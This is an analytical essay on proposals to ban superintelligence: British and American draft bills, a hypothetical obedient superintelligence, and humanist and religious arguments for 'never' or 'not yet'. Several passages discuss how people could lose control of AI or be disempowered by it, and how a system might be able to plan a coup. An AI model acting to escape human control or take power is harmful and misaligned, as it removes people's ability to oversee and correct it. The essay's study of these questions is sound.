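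The draft would also forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems choose or shape the research without a person approving each main stage in advance. The penalties are the same as for building a superintelligence. Anthropic already uses AI to do some of its research, so this offence is close to current practice. However, an assistant that writes code for a plan its users have approved would probably be legal.

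ControlAI rules out defences based on good intentions, voluntary safety codes, or the claim that the work was a by-product of research for some other purpose. Ball had asked supporters of a conditional ban which experiments they would allow, and this gives a fairly clear answer. Under the British draft, scientists could not build a superintelligence to study its safety, and much of the work leading up to one would also be risky for them. They could still do theoretical work, and experiments on weaker systems that did not improve the listed skills.

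Under ControlAI's draft, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions the developer took, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent anyone from developing one. If a laboratory invented a reliable off switch, most "not yet" advocates would consider that progress toward lifting the ban, but it would not help the laboratory under this part of the draft. Although ControlAI does not call its ban permanent, the people enforcing it would have no reason to ask whether superintelligence had become safe.

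They also could not make an exception if they thought it had, although the Home Secretary could add to the lists of restricted skills and research goals. The ban would also bind the Crown, meaning the government itself. At least inside Britain, this partly addresses Ball's fear that a state-approved group would gain a monopoly on the technology.

The law would have little direct force outside Britain. Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so a company could move its laboratory. ControlAI therefore wants to require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, hold a ministerial meeting on the risks at least every six months and report to Parliament each year. The treaty should include inspections and measures to induce reluctant countries to join. The Home Secretary would have to seek the treaty but not secure it, since no British law can make China or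 the United States sign. The draft sets no date or condition for ending the worldwide ban either.

### An obedient superintelligence under both texts

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a system far more capable than any person at science, programming, strategy and persuasion. The system does what its operators ask and stops when they tell it to, and years of hard testing have found no exceptions. The company wants to use it to design medicines.

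The American ban would clearly cover this system. The system exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the human-performance test has no exception for good behaviour. It would probably also meet the disempowerment test, which is about capability too, since a system that can plan and carry out a coup on request has that capability even if its operators only ask for medicines.

The British case depends on the word "can". The system presumably could break into police and military networks if its operators ordered it to, so it has the capability that ControlAI describes. The company's lawyers might reply that an obedient system does no damage by itself, any more than a rifle does, and that the law should punish an operator who misuses it. This is reasonable, but the text of the draft counts against it. ControlAI requires that the AI be able to exercise the precursor skills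 "independently", and spends a subsection explaining the word, but leaves it out of the definition of superintelligence. A court would probably conclude that a superintelligence need not act alone, and that the obedient system is illegal too.

The two texts could still give different results for a less capable system, because the American definition is wider for general ability and the British one is aimed more directly at danger to the state. An AI that was as good as an ordinary competent person at most office and laboratory work would meet the American human-performance test, but the British definition would not cover it if it posed no threat to the British army or police. An AI that was useless at nearly everything except hacking could be covered by the British definition alone, if it hacked well enough to disable the police but not well enough to help anyone overthrow or undermine a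 government.

In his speech to the Commons, Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. He also said that no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. Neither objection applies to the obedient system, which is under somebody's command and whose makers know how to control it. His bill would probably ban it anyway if it follows ControlAI's draft on this point.

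Under either bill, a company that wanted to build an obedient and well-tested superintelligence would first have to persuade legislators to change the law, and its executives would risk prison if they built it before then. People who think humans should never build superintelligence would be glad of this. "Not yet" advocates have more reason to hesitate, because such a system is close to what they have been waiting for. Some of them may still accept the requirement, since a legislature that changed its mind could provide the public consent they want.

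### Whether the American ban covers existing models

The human-performance test creates a more immediate problem, because some existing models may already meet it. They write software, draft contracts and answer medical questions about as well as many professionals. If OpenAI's president was right that Astra could count as artificial general intelligence, a ban on systems that "match" people across a broad range of tasks might cover it immediately.

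The summary gives no comparison group and does not define how broad the range of tasks must be. Both matter, because matching an average adult on short written questions is much easier than matching an experienced engineer on a year-long project. The sponsors could have used the stricter "surpass" from their announcement, which would have excluded systems that only equal people but would not have settled which people to use for comparison.

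The structure of the bill suggests that the sponsors do not mean to ban current models. They would pause advanced AI until an agency could set rules for it, and there would be little left to pause if today's best models already counted as superintelligence. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems supports this reading, but some of his other statements fit it less well. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted him as saying that AI models have become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". He then called on Congress to "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". If he meant the same systems both times, he was asking for a ban on models that companies have already built.

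The new agency would supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence, so a company might have to delete a product that its customers use every day. Many people who would permanently ban a future superintelligence would not vote to destroy the software they use now. The sponsors could avoid much of this problem by defining superintelligence as a system that exceeds a named comparison group, such as experts in each field, on nearly all cognitive tasks.

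### Supporters who expect the ban to end

The American bill had supporters inside the AI companies. Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, welcomed a ban "for the foreseeable future", and an OpenAI researcher backed the bill while saying that superintelligence could go extremely right. Neither remark is a reason for a permanent ban. Someone who thinks superintelligence might go extremely right must expect a permanent ban to deprive humanity of something very valuable, unless a later Congress repeals it in time.

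"Not yet" advocates may still have been sensible to support a permanent ban. A person who thinks the danger is close may prefer a ban that lasts too long to no ban, because Congress can repeal a ban but cannot undo an extinction. Conditions also give companies something to argue about. If a statute allowed superintelligence once it was "safe", a company in a hurry would hire experts to testify that its system was safe. But a "not yet" advocate who votes for a permanent ban is relying on future politicians to repeal it, and they might do so very late, or never, even if the research succeeded.

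The sponsors' own reasons also don't match the bill's wording. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office recalled that Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely, until safeguards were in place. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 to pause or delay its models. Sanders's office complained that the companies had done nothing meaningful to honour these promises, and presented the bill as a way to make them keep them. But the companies had promised to stop only while their safeguards fell short, so a law that enforced those promises would be a conditional ban.

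### Reception and progress

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support Sobel's bill. Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signers ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement.

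Sobel had written in PoliticsHome that over 125 parliamentarians recognised superintelligence as a security threat and supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The letter to Burnham has a little over half as many names. Some of the others may not have got round to signing it, but it's also easier to support "binding regulations" than to support creating a crime punishable by life imprisonment.

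Burnham's government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. ControlAI had built its definition around that kind of risk, so the dispute was partly about how much to forbid. A month later, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government wanted to be a world leader on AI regulation but was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

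The American bill has less visible support in Congress. Republicans hold the majority there, and the Trump administration favours rapid AI development. Some who worry about advanced AI have not backed the bill either, including the Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group. Axios saw the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, even if the bill fails. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

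After the government's refusal, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on developing superintelligence and for an international agreement, according to Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026). Sobel's bill was next due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, on Friday 13 November.

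UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill twelfth among 28 that day. The Commons takes such bills in order until 2:30 p.m. and rarely gets beyond the first few. After that, a bill can go forward only if no MP in the chamber objects, and a government that opposes a bill can easily find an MP to object. Sobel's bill almost certainly did not get its second reading that day.

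## Humanist arguments that people should never build superintelligence

Humanist writers argue, without appealing to God, that even a harmless superintelligence would spoil something people value about human life, such as running their own affairs or achieving things by their own effort.

Anthony Aguirre made an unusually full case of this kind in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), seven months before the Future of Life Institute, which he runs, released its statement on superintelligence.

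### Aguirre's closed gates

Aguirre wants governments to close the "gates" to general AI and superintelligence. He defines general AI as a system that combines autonomy, breadth and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system that lacks one of these would be easier to manage, so he would allow a self-driving car, which acts alone but only drives, and a very capable assistant that does little on its own initiative.

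His case begins with competition. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions has to use it too. She cannot follow how the system gets its results, but its advice is consistently good, and eventually her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". Military commanders and political parties face the same pressure. In this story, people lose control without wanting to give it up and without any machine rebelling.

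Aguirre thinks people could not keep control of a superintelligence even if they tried. He compares them to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require the company to do whatever the fern wants, but the fern could not understand what the company was doing or act fast enough to correct it. A superintelligence might still treat people well, but the future would "belong to it, not us", which Aguirre counts as the end of the human era.

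Aguirre's position is "not yet", although his arguments above sound like a case for "never". He says several times that the gates he wants closed could reopen. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* about what to build instead, he writes of choosing not to supplant humanity "at least for a while!" and of waiting until general AI can be built in a guaranteed safe way. In the last chapter, *The choice before us*, he says that going further "continues to be ours to pursue", given strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue. These conditions are close to those in the 2025 statement.

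Aguirre writes that people may one day choose "more sovereign" systems, which would be less like tools and more like wise and powerful benefactors. Such a system would presumably not take orders. So Aguirre does not rule out people living under a superior mind, but he thinks humanity as a whole should decide, rather than companies and governments in a race. A reader persuaded by the fern comparison may wonder how humanity could ever be sure enough of a benefactor to choose one. Aguirre's main hope is that engineers will build AI by quite different methods and prove mathematically that it is safe.

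The limits that Aguirre proposes would also need regular updating. He would cap the computation that developers may use to train and run an AI, because governments can count specialised chips much more easily than they can police software. But he notes that in image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, developers could match today's performance in ten years with about one ten-thousandth of the computation (2.5 to the tenth power is roughly 9,500). To maintain a permanent ban, governments would have to keep lowering the cap indefinitely or switch to rules about capabilities.

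### Joy and McKibben on giving up a technology

Two earlier writers came closer to "never". In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) because their products might copy themselves and because a small group could misuse them without large factories or rare materials. He also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people drift into depending on machines until they can no longer switch them off. Joy regarded Kaczynski as a murderer but saw some merit in his reasoning, which is much like Aguirre's.

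Joy proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should give up the technologies that are too dangerous and even stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He gave no conditions for resuming the work. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which a treaty later extended to other countries. But Joy argued mostly from danger, so if engineers could make self-copying machines harmless, most of his reasons would no longer apply. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such broad relinquishment, and that the work would continue in secret.

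Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, gave a more purely humanist argument in *Enough* (2003). He mainly opposed engineering genes that children would inherit, but he extended the argument to intelligent robots and nanotechnology. McKibben described running a marathon and argued that the race would lose its point for a runner with engineered genes, because even if the engineering were safe, she could never tell how much of the achievement was hers. He thought people in rich countries already had long and comfortable lives, and that the ability to say "enough" was one of the best things about human beings.

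McKibben knew that readers would doubt whether a society could hold to such a decision, so he offered examples. The Amish judge each new technology by what it would do to their community. Japan largely turned away from firearms in the seventeenth century. But Japan rearmed quickly in the nineteenth century after American warships arrived, so the example also suggests that renunciation is hard to sustain when rivals have not joined.

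### Self-government

The first premise of the argument from self-government is that people ought to decide the direction of their own societies, even when someone else would decide better. Most supporters of democracy already believe this, since they would not exchange their parliament for a wiser king. The second premise is that people will stop deciding once superintelligence exists, either because it seizes power or because they come to rely on it for everything. The conclusion is that people should not build it.

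The claim about democracy is an argument only against handing over authority. To justify a ban on building superintelligence, a humanist also needs the prediction, which could be wrong. Aguirre's example of the chief executive is one reason to believe it. Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the 2025 statement, has described another way it could come true. He fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more (quoted in Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elections could continue, but voters would be choosing between policies that no human could understand.

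Voters already depend on central bankers and epidemiologists whose work they cannot check, though other experts can check it and a parliament can dismiss a central banker. The argument depends on whether people could dismiss a superintelligence once hospitals, armies and banks all relied on it.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) discusses "handover", in which humanity permanently entrusts its future to AI. She quotes Scott Alexander, who suggests that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks how most of humanity would have consented to the handover.

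If a large majority did vote for a handover, their consent would raise a problem similar to one John Stuart Mill considered in *On Liberty*. Somebody who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to end it, and Mill thought no principle of freedom could require others to honour the sale. People who voted for a permanent handover would also be using their freedom to end it, and they would bind later generations who never voted. A handover that people could cancel would be much easier to defend, because it would be ordinary delegation.

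Self-government is a weak basis for "never", though. If people should decide their own future, a later generation might decide to build superintelligence. A ban leaves that generation the choice, whereas a superintelligence might take it away. Self-government is therefore a good reason to refuse now, but it gives little reason to bind people in 2300 to the same decision.

### Meaning

Aguirre writes that even if superintelligence went well, people would be "spoiled children". The worry is that much of what makes a life worthwhile is working towards results that matter and would not happen otherwise. A superintelligence could produce any such result better and faster, so nothing important would depend on human effort. On this view, people should not build a machine that would make their efforts pointless.

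The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, examined this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes the loss of jobs from a more thorough redundancy in which even leisure loses its practical purpose. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept everyone fit, or study if a machine could put knowledge straight into the brain. But he thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as players of a game do. Some purposes would still need a particular person. A woman who wants to honour her father by tending his grave can't send a robot, because the point is that she does it herself.

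Bostrom's reply works well for sport. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still compete in tournaments. The reply also covers McKibben's example of the marathon, since people still run marathons although cars have long been faster. It is less comforting to a doctor, who did not take up medicine as a game. If machines cured every illness, she could still practise diagnosis as a hobby, but she would no longer be helping anyone get well. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose would shrink, and asks whether the other goods might make up for them.

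People could lose meaning in this way without handing over any authority. An obedient superintelligence that designed medicines would still leave human medical researchers with nothing to discover. A society could build one and forbid its use in certain fields, but most people would think it cruel to refuse cures so that researchers could have the satisfaction of finding them. Never building a superintelligence would withhold the same cures, though the cruelty is less obvious because nobody can point to the medicine that patients are missing.

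The argument also applies to machines that most advocates of a ban would allow. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis without superintelligence, other mathematicians lost a goal that some of them had pursued for decades. Aguirre expects a great deal of work to disappear even under a ban. Someone who accepts tool AI must therefore explain why losing some purposes is tolerable but losing nearly all of them is not. They can argue that a town can recover from losing one employer but perhaps not from losing all of them, but this makes the objection to superintelligence a matter of degree.

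### Dignity

Immanuel Kant held that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a being with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. If people have dignity in this sense, anyone who builds superintelligence to replace humanity treats them as if they had an equivalent or were an inferior version of something better, so nobody should build it. The Keep the Future Human campaign site has a slogan to this effect, "We must not build AI to replace humans". Lawmakers made a similar appeal to dignity when they banned human reproductive cloning.

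Some people describe humanity as a stage in producing something else. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls human beings "an intermediary step" and a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk has also used the word "bootloader". The dignity argument is effective against this view, because anyone who values people only as a bootloader has no reason to value them once superintelligence exists.

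The argument has much less force against a company that wants to cure diseases. The company can use Kant's definition to reply that if people have a worth that does not depend on their abilities, a cleverer machine cannot take it from them, any more than a fast runner lowers the dignity of a slow one. An advocate may answer that people lose respect in practice once nobody needs them. That is often true, as many unemployed workers know, but it depends on how others behave, which laws and customs could change.

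Dignity therefore rules out building superintelligence in order to replace people. It probably also rules out a handover in which people live as well-kept animals. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk expects something similar, with superintelligence making the human race "like pet Labradors". But the argument does not forbid the obedient system that designs medicines, as long as its makers do not want it to replace humanity.

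### Loyalty to humankind

Defenders of loyalty to humankind argue that people owe special concern to their own species, as parents do to their own children. Parents who save their own child from a fire before a stranger's child have done nothing wrong, and most people would think less of them if they tossed a coin to decide whom to save first. These defenders conclude that building superintelligence would be a betrayal, because it would be what Aguirre calls a "successor species".

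Critics answer that this favours one species without a good reason. The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of "speciesism" famous in his defence of animals, arguing that similar interests deserve equal weight regardless of species. If digital minds were happier, wiser and kinder than people, preferring people might look like preferring one's own race. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it.

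The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without human beings. He thought the proper question then is which side you are on. People can care about human life because it is their own, without believing that humans rank first in the universe. This seems right as a defence of resisting replacement, but it does not justify ignoring the interests of other minds, just as loyalty to your own child does not justify injuring somebody else's. Nobody yet knows whether an AI feels anything. If it does not, replacing humanity with it would also destroy everything that Singer cares about.

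A person loyal to humanity could accept a superintelligence that serves people, and might even want one. But if the machine had experiences and wishes of its own, keeping it obedient would look like slavery, and setting it free would create the rival that a loyal person wants to avoid. Anyone who objects to both has a reason never to build a conscious superintelligence, though not a reason to reject every kind.

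### What waiting costs people alive now

Loyalty to humankind must include loyalty to people who are ill today. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases will take longer without general AI, and he calls this "a real cost", but he argues that humanity can wait until the technology is safe and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. This is too optimistic. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a twenty-year wait, although nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence would have saved.

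Even so, the risk can justify a long wait. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco's AI world put the chance of human extinction at 10% or higher. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur worldwide from all causes in thirteen years. If waiting would remove this risk completely, a thirteen-year wait would be worth it even if superintelligence could have prevented every death from the day it was built. A much longer wait would be worth it if superintelligence would have prevented only some deaths, or if future generations count as well.

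Aguirre can use this calculation because the delay he proposes is temporary. Under a permanent ban, the later benefits he expects would never arrive, and the number of people who had missed them would keep growing. A "never" advocate therefore has to argue either that tool AI will eventually bring most of the same cures or that people should accept going without them.

In January 2024 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who signed as H.F. favored a future without general AI, in which every human being grows up, ages and dies within about a hundred years for as long as the species lasts. H.F. asked why people should not just accept the human condition as it was, since the surest protection against a hostile AI is never to invent one. H.F. noted that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, would not say that general AI should never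 be built. H.F.'s position applies McKibben's "enough" to everything at once, and few people would choose it for a sick child. By the middle of that month H.F. no longer believed that anyone could halt technology permanently, but had not changed position on which future would be better.

### "Never hand over" and "never build"

In November 2026, a public quarrel showed how many people will say "never" to handing authority to AI while continuing to build it. Mills reported on the 25th that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. By analogy, they argue that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

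The comparison with self-driving cars supports a weaker conclusion than the people who make it want, because someone can accept that a machine should drive, or even perform surgery, without agreeing that it should decide what a society is for. A passenger lets the car steer but still chooses the destination, and can travel another way the next day.

In his reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Society, Amodei wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He therefore accepts the democratic premise of the self-government argument, even though his company is trying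 to build very powerful AI.

Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. According to Mills, he said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

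Amodei's rivals had taken the same public position. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither offered to stop building. Amodei complained that competitors were using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing their products much. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic.

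Dean Ball opposes both a handover to machines and a ban on superintelligence. He argued against the 2025 statement in his debate with Tegmark, and has since joined OpenAI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in October he told an audience at Harvard to reject the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. Ball said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

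Opponents of a handover can avoid supporting a ban only if people could build superintelligence and stay in charge of it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this is possible. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is not at least as doomed. If he is right, anyone who says "never hand over" ought to say "never build" as well, or at least "not until somebody has a better plan". Mowshowitz would like to see such a plan, so his is still a "not yet" argument.

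On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the demand for control permanent when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question him, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, and independent experts should check how developers manage them. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

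None of these guardrails bans building anything, and Burnham's government had already refused to support Sobel's bill. Burnham's "always" is in one way a weaker demand than the "not yet" of the 2025 statement, because it would let a company start work on superintelligence now if it could keep the system under control. The obedient designer of medicines would satisfy it, even if human researchers had nothing left to discover. But if people can no more control a superintelligence than a fern can control General Motors, no company could ever comply, and Burnham's demand amounts to a permanent ban, though he didn't intend one.

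## Religious arguments for renouncing superintelligence

A believer can object to superintelligence on the ground that God has kept some powers for himself or given some tasks to people alone, a reason no humanist shares. That objection could hold even if superintelligence were perfectly safe and everybody wanted it. But most religious leaders who speak about advanced AI ask for regulation, and one of the few who have asked for a halt to superintelligence specifically attached a condition.

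### The Bishop of Hereford's moratorium

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether Britain should propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Richard Jackson, the Bishop of Hereford, spoke in favour. In his speech, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces from the official record, he defined intelligence as the ability to learn, understand and think logically. He saw little to fear in a machine that did this better than people in the service of the common good. He worried about a machine that could set its own goals, because good decisions also need wisdom and love. He defined love, following the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, as "to will the good of another". He concluded that a moratorium was the only safe way forward "until such time as these virtues can be woven into machines", with protections to shut the machines down safely.

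The bishop also credited Aquinas with the remark that the greatest minds are capable of the greatest vices as well as the greatest virtues, and Church Times' *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026) repeated the attribution. The line is from Descartes, but the bishop's argument doesn't depend on it.

"Until such time" puts him in the "not yet" camp, and his other speeches are consistent with that position. The day after the debate, he opposed an amendment that would have kept AI out of every function under the assisted dying bill, calling it "too blunt an instrument", according to Church in Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026). In a later debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bishop of Hereford debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026), he asked for international "guardrails at the point of development", a milder demand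 than a moratorium.

Whether anyone could meet the bishop's condition depends on how much of Aquinas he accepts. Aquinas thought that only a being with an intellect can will anything, that the human intellect is immaterial, and that God creates each human soul directly. On this view, engineers can only arrange matter, so they might build a machine that acts as a loving person would, but it would not love anyone. A strict follower of Aquinas who adopted the bishop's wording would be asking for a permanent ban.

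The bishop himself is less definite. He found it "hard to see" how an algorithm could capture the way people weigh love and reason together, which is weaker than calling it impossible, and he noted that some developers are trying to build virtue into machine decisions. An Anglican can use Aquinas's definition of love without accepting his theory of the soul. If "woven into machines" means only that a machine reliably acts as a wise and loving person would, the condition is close to requiring an aligned AI with an off switch, which engineers might one day build.

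Developers who built a wise and loving machine would still have to convince people that they had. We judge whether a friend loves us partly by what she does and partly by knowing from our own experience what love is like. We can judge a machine only by what it does, and its developers have trained it to do things people approve of. This is presumably why the bishop also wants an off switch, which nobody would need for a machine whose wisdom and love were beyond doubt.

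He also praised his fellow peers for deliberating "in community". He said that love leads them to opposite conclusions about assisted dying, and that they argue, compromise and sometimes change their minds. If a machine must have this virtue too, it would need, besides goodwill and good judgment, to take part in human arguments without settling them all, which would be odd for something that was nearly always right.

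### The Vatican

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture published "Antiqua et Nova", a note on human and artificial intelligence. "Antiqua et Nova" mentions superintelligence only briefly, as something some people hope for and others fear. Its main argument is that AI is a product of human intelligence and not another form of it, because human understanding involves a body, relationships with other people and a search for truth. It calls for people to use AI with care, "only as a tool to complement human intelligence", and so takes neither the "never" nor the "not yet" position.

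The view that a machine can never truly understand anything is not much help to advocates of a ban. If it is correct, no company can build a rival to the human soul, so there is no sacrilege to forbid. A program without a soul could still cause ordinary harm, such as breaking into a power grid, but engineers might reduce those dangers.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has made AI a central concern of his papacy. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed his encyclical on AI (a letter that ranks among a pope's most authoritative teachings) on the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the rights of industrial workers. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes AI in one heading as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". The Associated Press reporter Winfield writes in *Contradicting Trump, Pope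 Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that the pope used the encyclical to call for robust regulation and a slowdown. A slowdown goes further than anything in "Antiqua et Nova", but it would still allow AI development to continue.

Leo's firmest prohibition concerns a use of AI. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he declared it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. In August he told Catholic legislators that "your task is not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). This advice is fairly clear evidence that he did not want them to pass a ban.

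Leo came closest to the campaigners' position on 30 October, when he addressed a Vatican meeting that the Future of Life Institute had co-sponsored. The AI scientist Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, quotes him as saying that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. Leo added that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control (Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). A campaigner could reasonably quote this against superintelligence as companies now pursue it. But Leo spoke of rejecting applications, and his criticism would not apply to a system that was both powerful and controllable. He called it "most urgent" to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Newsday's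 *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

The Catholic Church sometimes completely forbids people to make something, as it does with human cloning, so Leo could have used stronger language if he thought building superintelligence was wrong in itself. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* reports that as recently as 2 December he encouraged Nobel peace laureates to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace".

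### Other religious bodies

No major religious body appears to have called for permanently renouncing superintelligence, and few have addressed it separately from AI in general. *AI takeover*, a September 2026 article in Evangelicals Now, describes Christians as only "beginning to weigh in". *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) reports that religious groups' joint appeals in summer 2026 mostly asked for nuclear disarmament as AI enters weapons systems.

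Archbishop Sarah Mullally, the Church of England's most senior bishop, is more cautious than the Bishop of Hereford. She opened a Lords debate in June by asking, "Does AI make human life more human?" She warned that AI could become the "tool of the autocrat", according to Clerical Whispers' *Potentially harmful AI risks ‘fundamental breakdown in trust across society’* (2026). Her warnings are about what people may do with AI, so her position is "with care".

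American evangelicals considered very capable machines earlier than most. In a 2019 statement of principles, a group of evangelical leaders expected AI that "will far surpass many human abilities" and did not ask anyone to stop building it. They denied that such a machine could ever equal a human being in worth, and that people should use technology to usurp the "dominion and stewardship" that God has entrusted solely to humanity. This rules out handing authority to a superintelligence, but not building one that takes orders.

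Johnnie Moore, whose comment on the 2025 statement leaned towards "never", had gone further in a letter he and another evangelical pastor, Samuel Rodriguez, sent to President Trump in May 2025. They wanted rapid progress on tools that cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Their stated objection, as in Moore's comment, was to machines beyond anyone's control.

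Some congregations may be more hostile to AI than their leaders' statements suggest. *AI Has a God Problem*, a Wall Street Journal article (Higgins, 2026), describes Joseph Hutchinson, a South Carolina pastor who told his Baptist congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson has preached for roughly fifty years and says he hears more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including wars and the economy. A sermon about the end times is not a policy proposal, though, and someone who believes that the Book of Revelation foretells AI may doubt that Congress can prevent it.

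Jewish and Muslim leaders joined the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023, and Buddhist and Hindu leaders followed at a ceremony in Hiroshima in 2024. The Call's signers want AI to be transparent, inclusive, reliable and accountable. Signing does not require renouncing anything, and Microsoft and IBM, which were among the first to sign, would probably not have joined if it did.

Buddhist scholars have less reason than Aquinas to think that a machine could never be wise. Most Buddhists deny that people have a permanent soul, so they don't need to explain how an engineer could make one. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could one day enter a computer. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom has argued that developers should aim at "machine enlightenment", by which he means ethical as well as technical excellence.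 This resembles the Bishop of Hereford's condition, but Hongladarom offers it as a goal for engineers, not as a reason to stop them.

### Kingsnorth's refusal

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who converted to Orthodox Christianity, comes closer to "never" than any of these leaders. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he uses "the Machine" to mean a way of life in which technology, money and the state replace nature, local custom and prayer with things people can measure and control. He regards AI as the Machine's latest product, and he takes seriously the idea that AI's builders are giving a body to some spiritual power they do not understand.

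No safety test would satisfy Kingsnorth, because even a superintelligence that worked perfectly would bring the world he dreads, in which people have finished replacing what God gave them with what they have made. So he argues for outright refusal, but mainly by individuals, families and communities. He recommends a kind of technological fasting, in which some people set themselves limits, such as doing without a smartphone, and others give up digital technology almost entirely.

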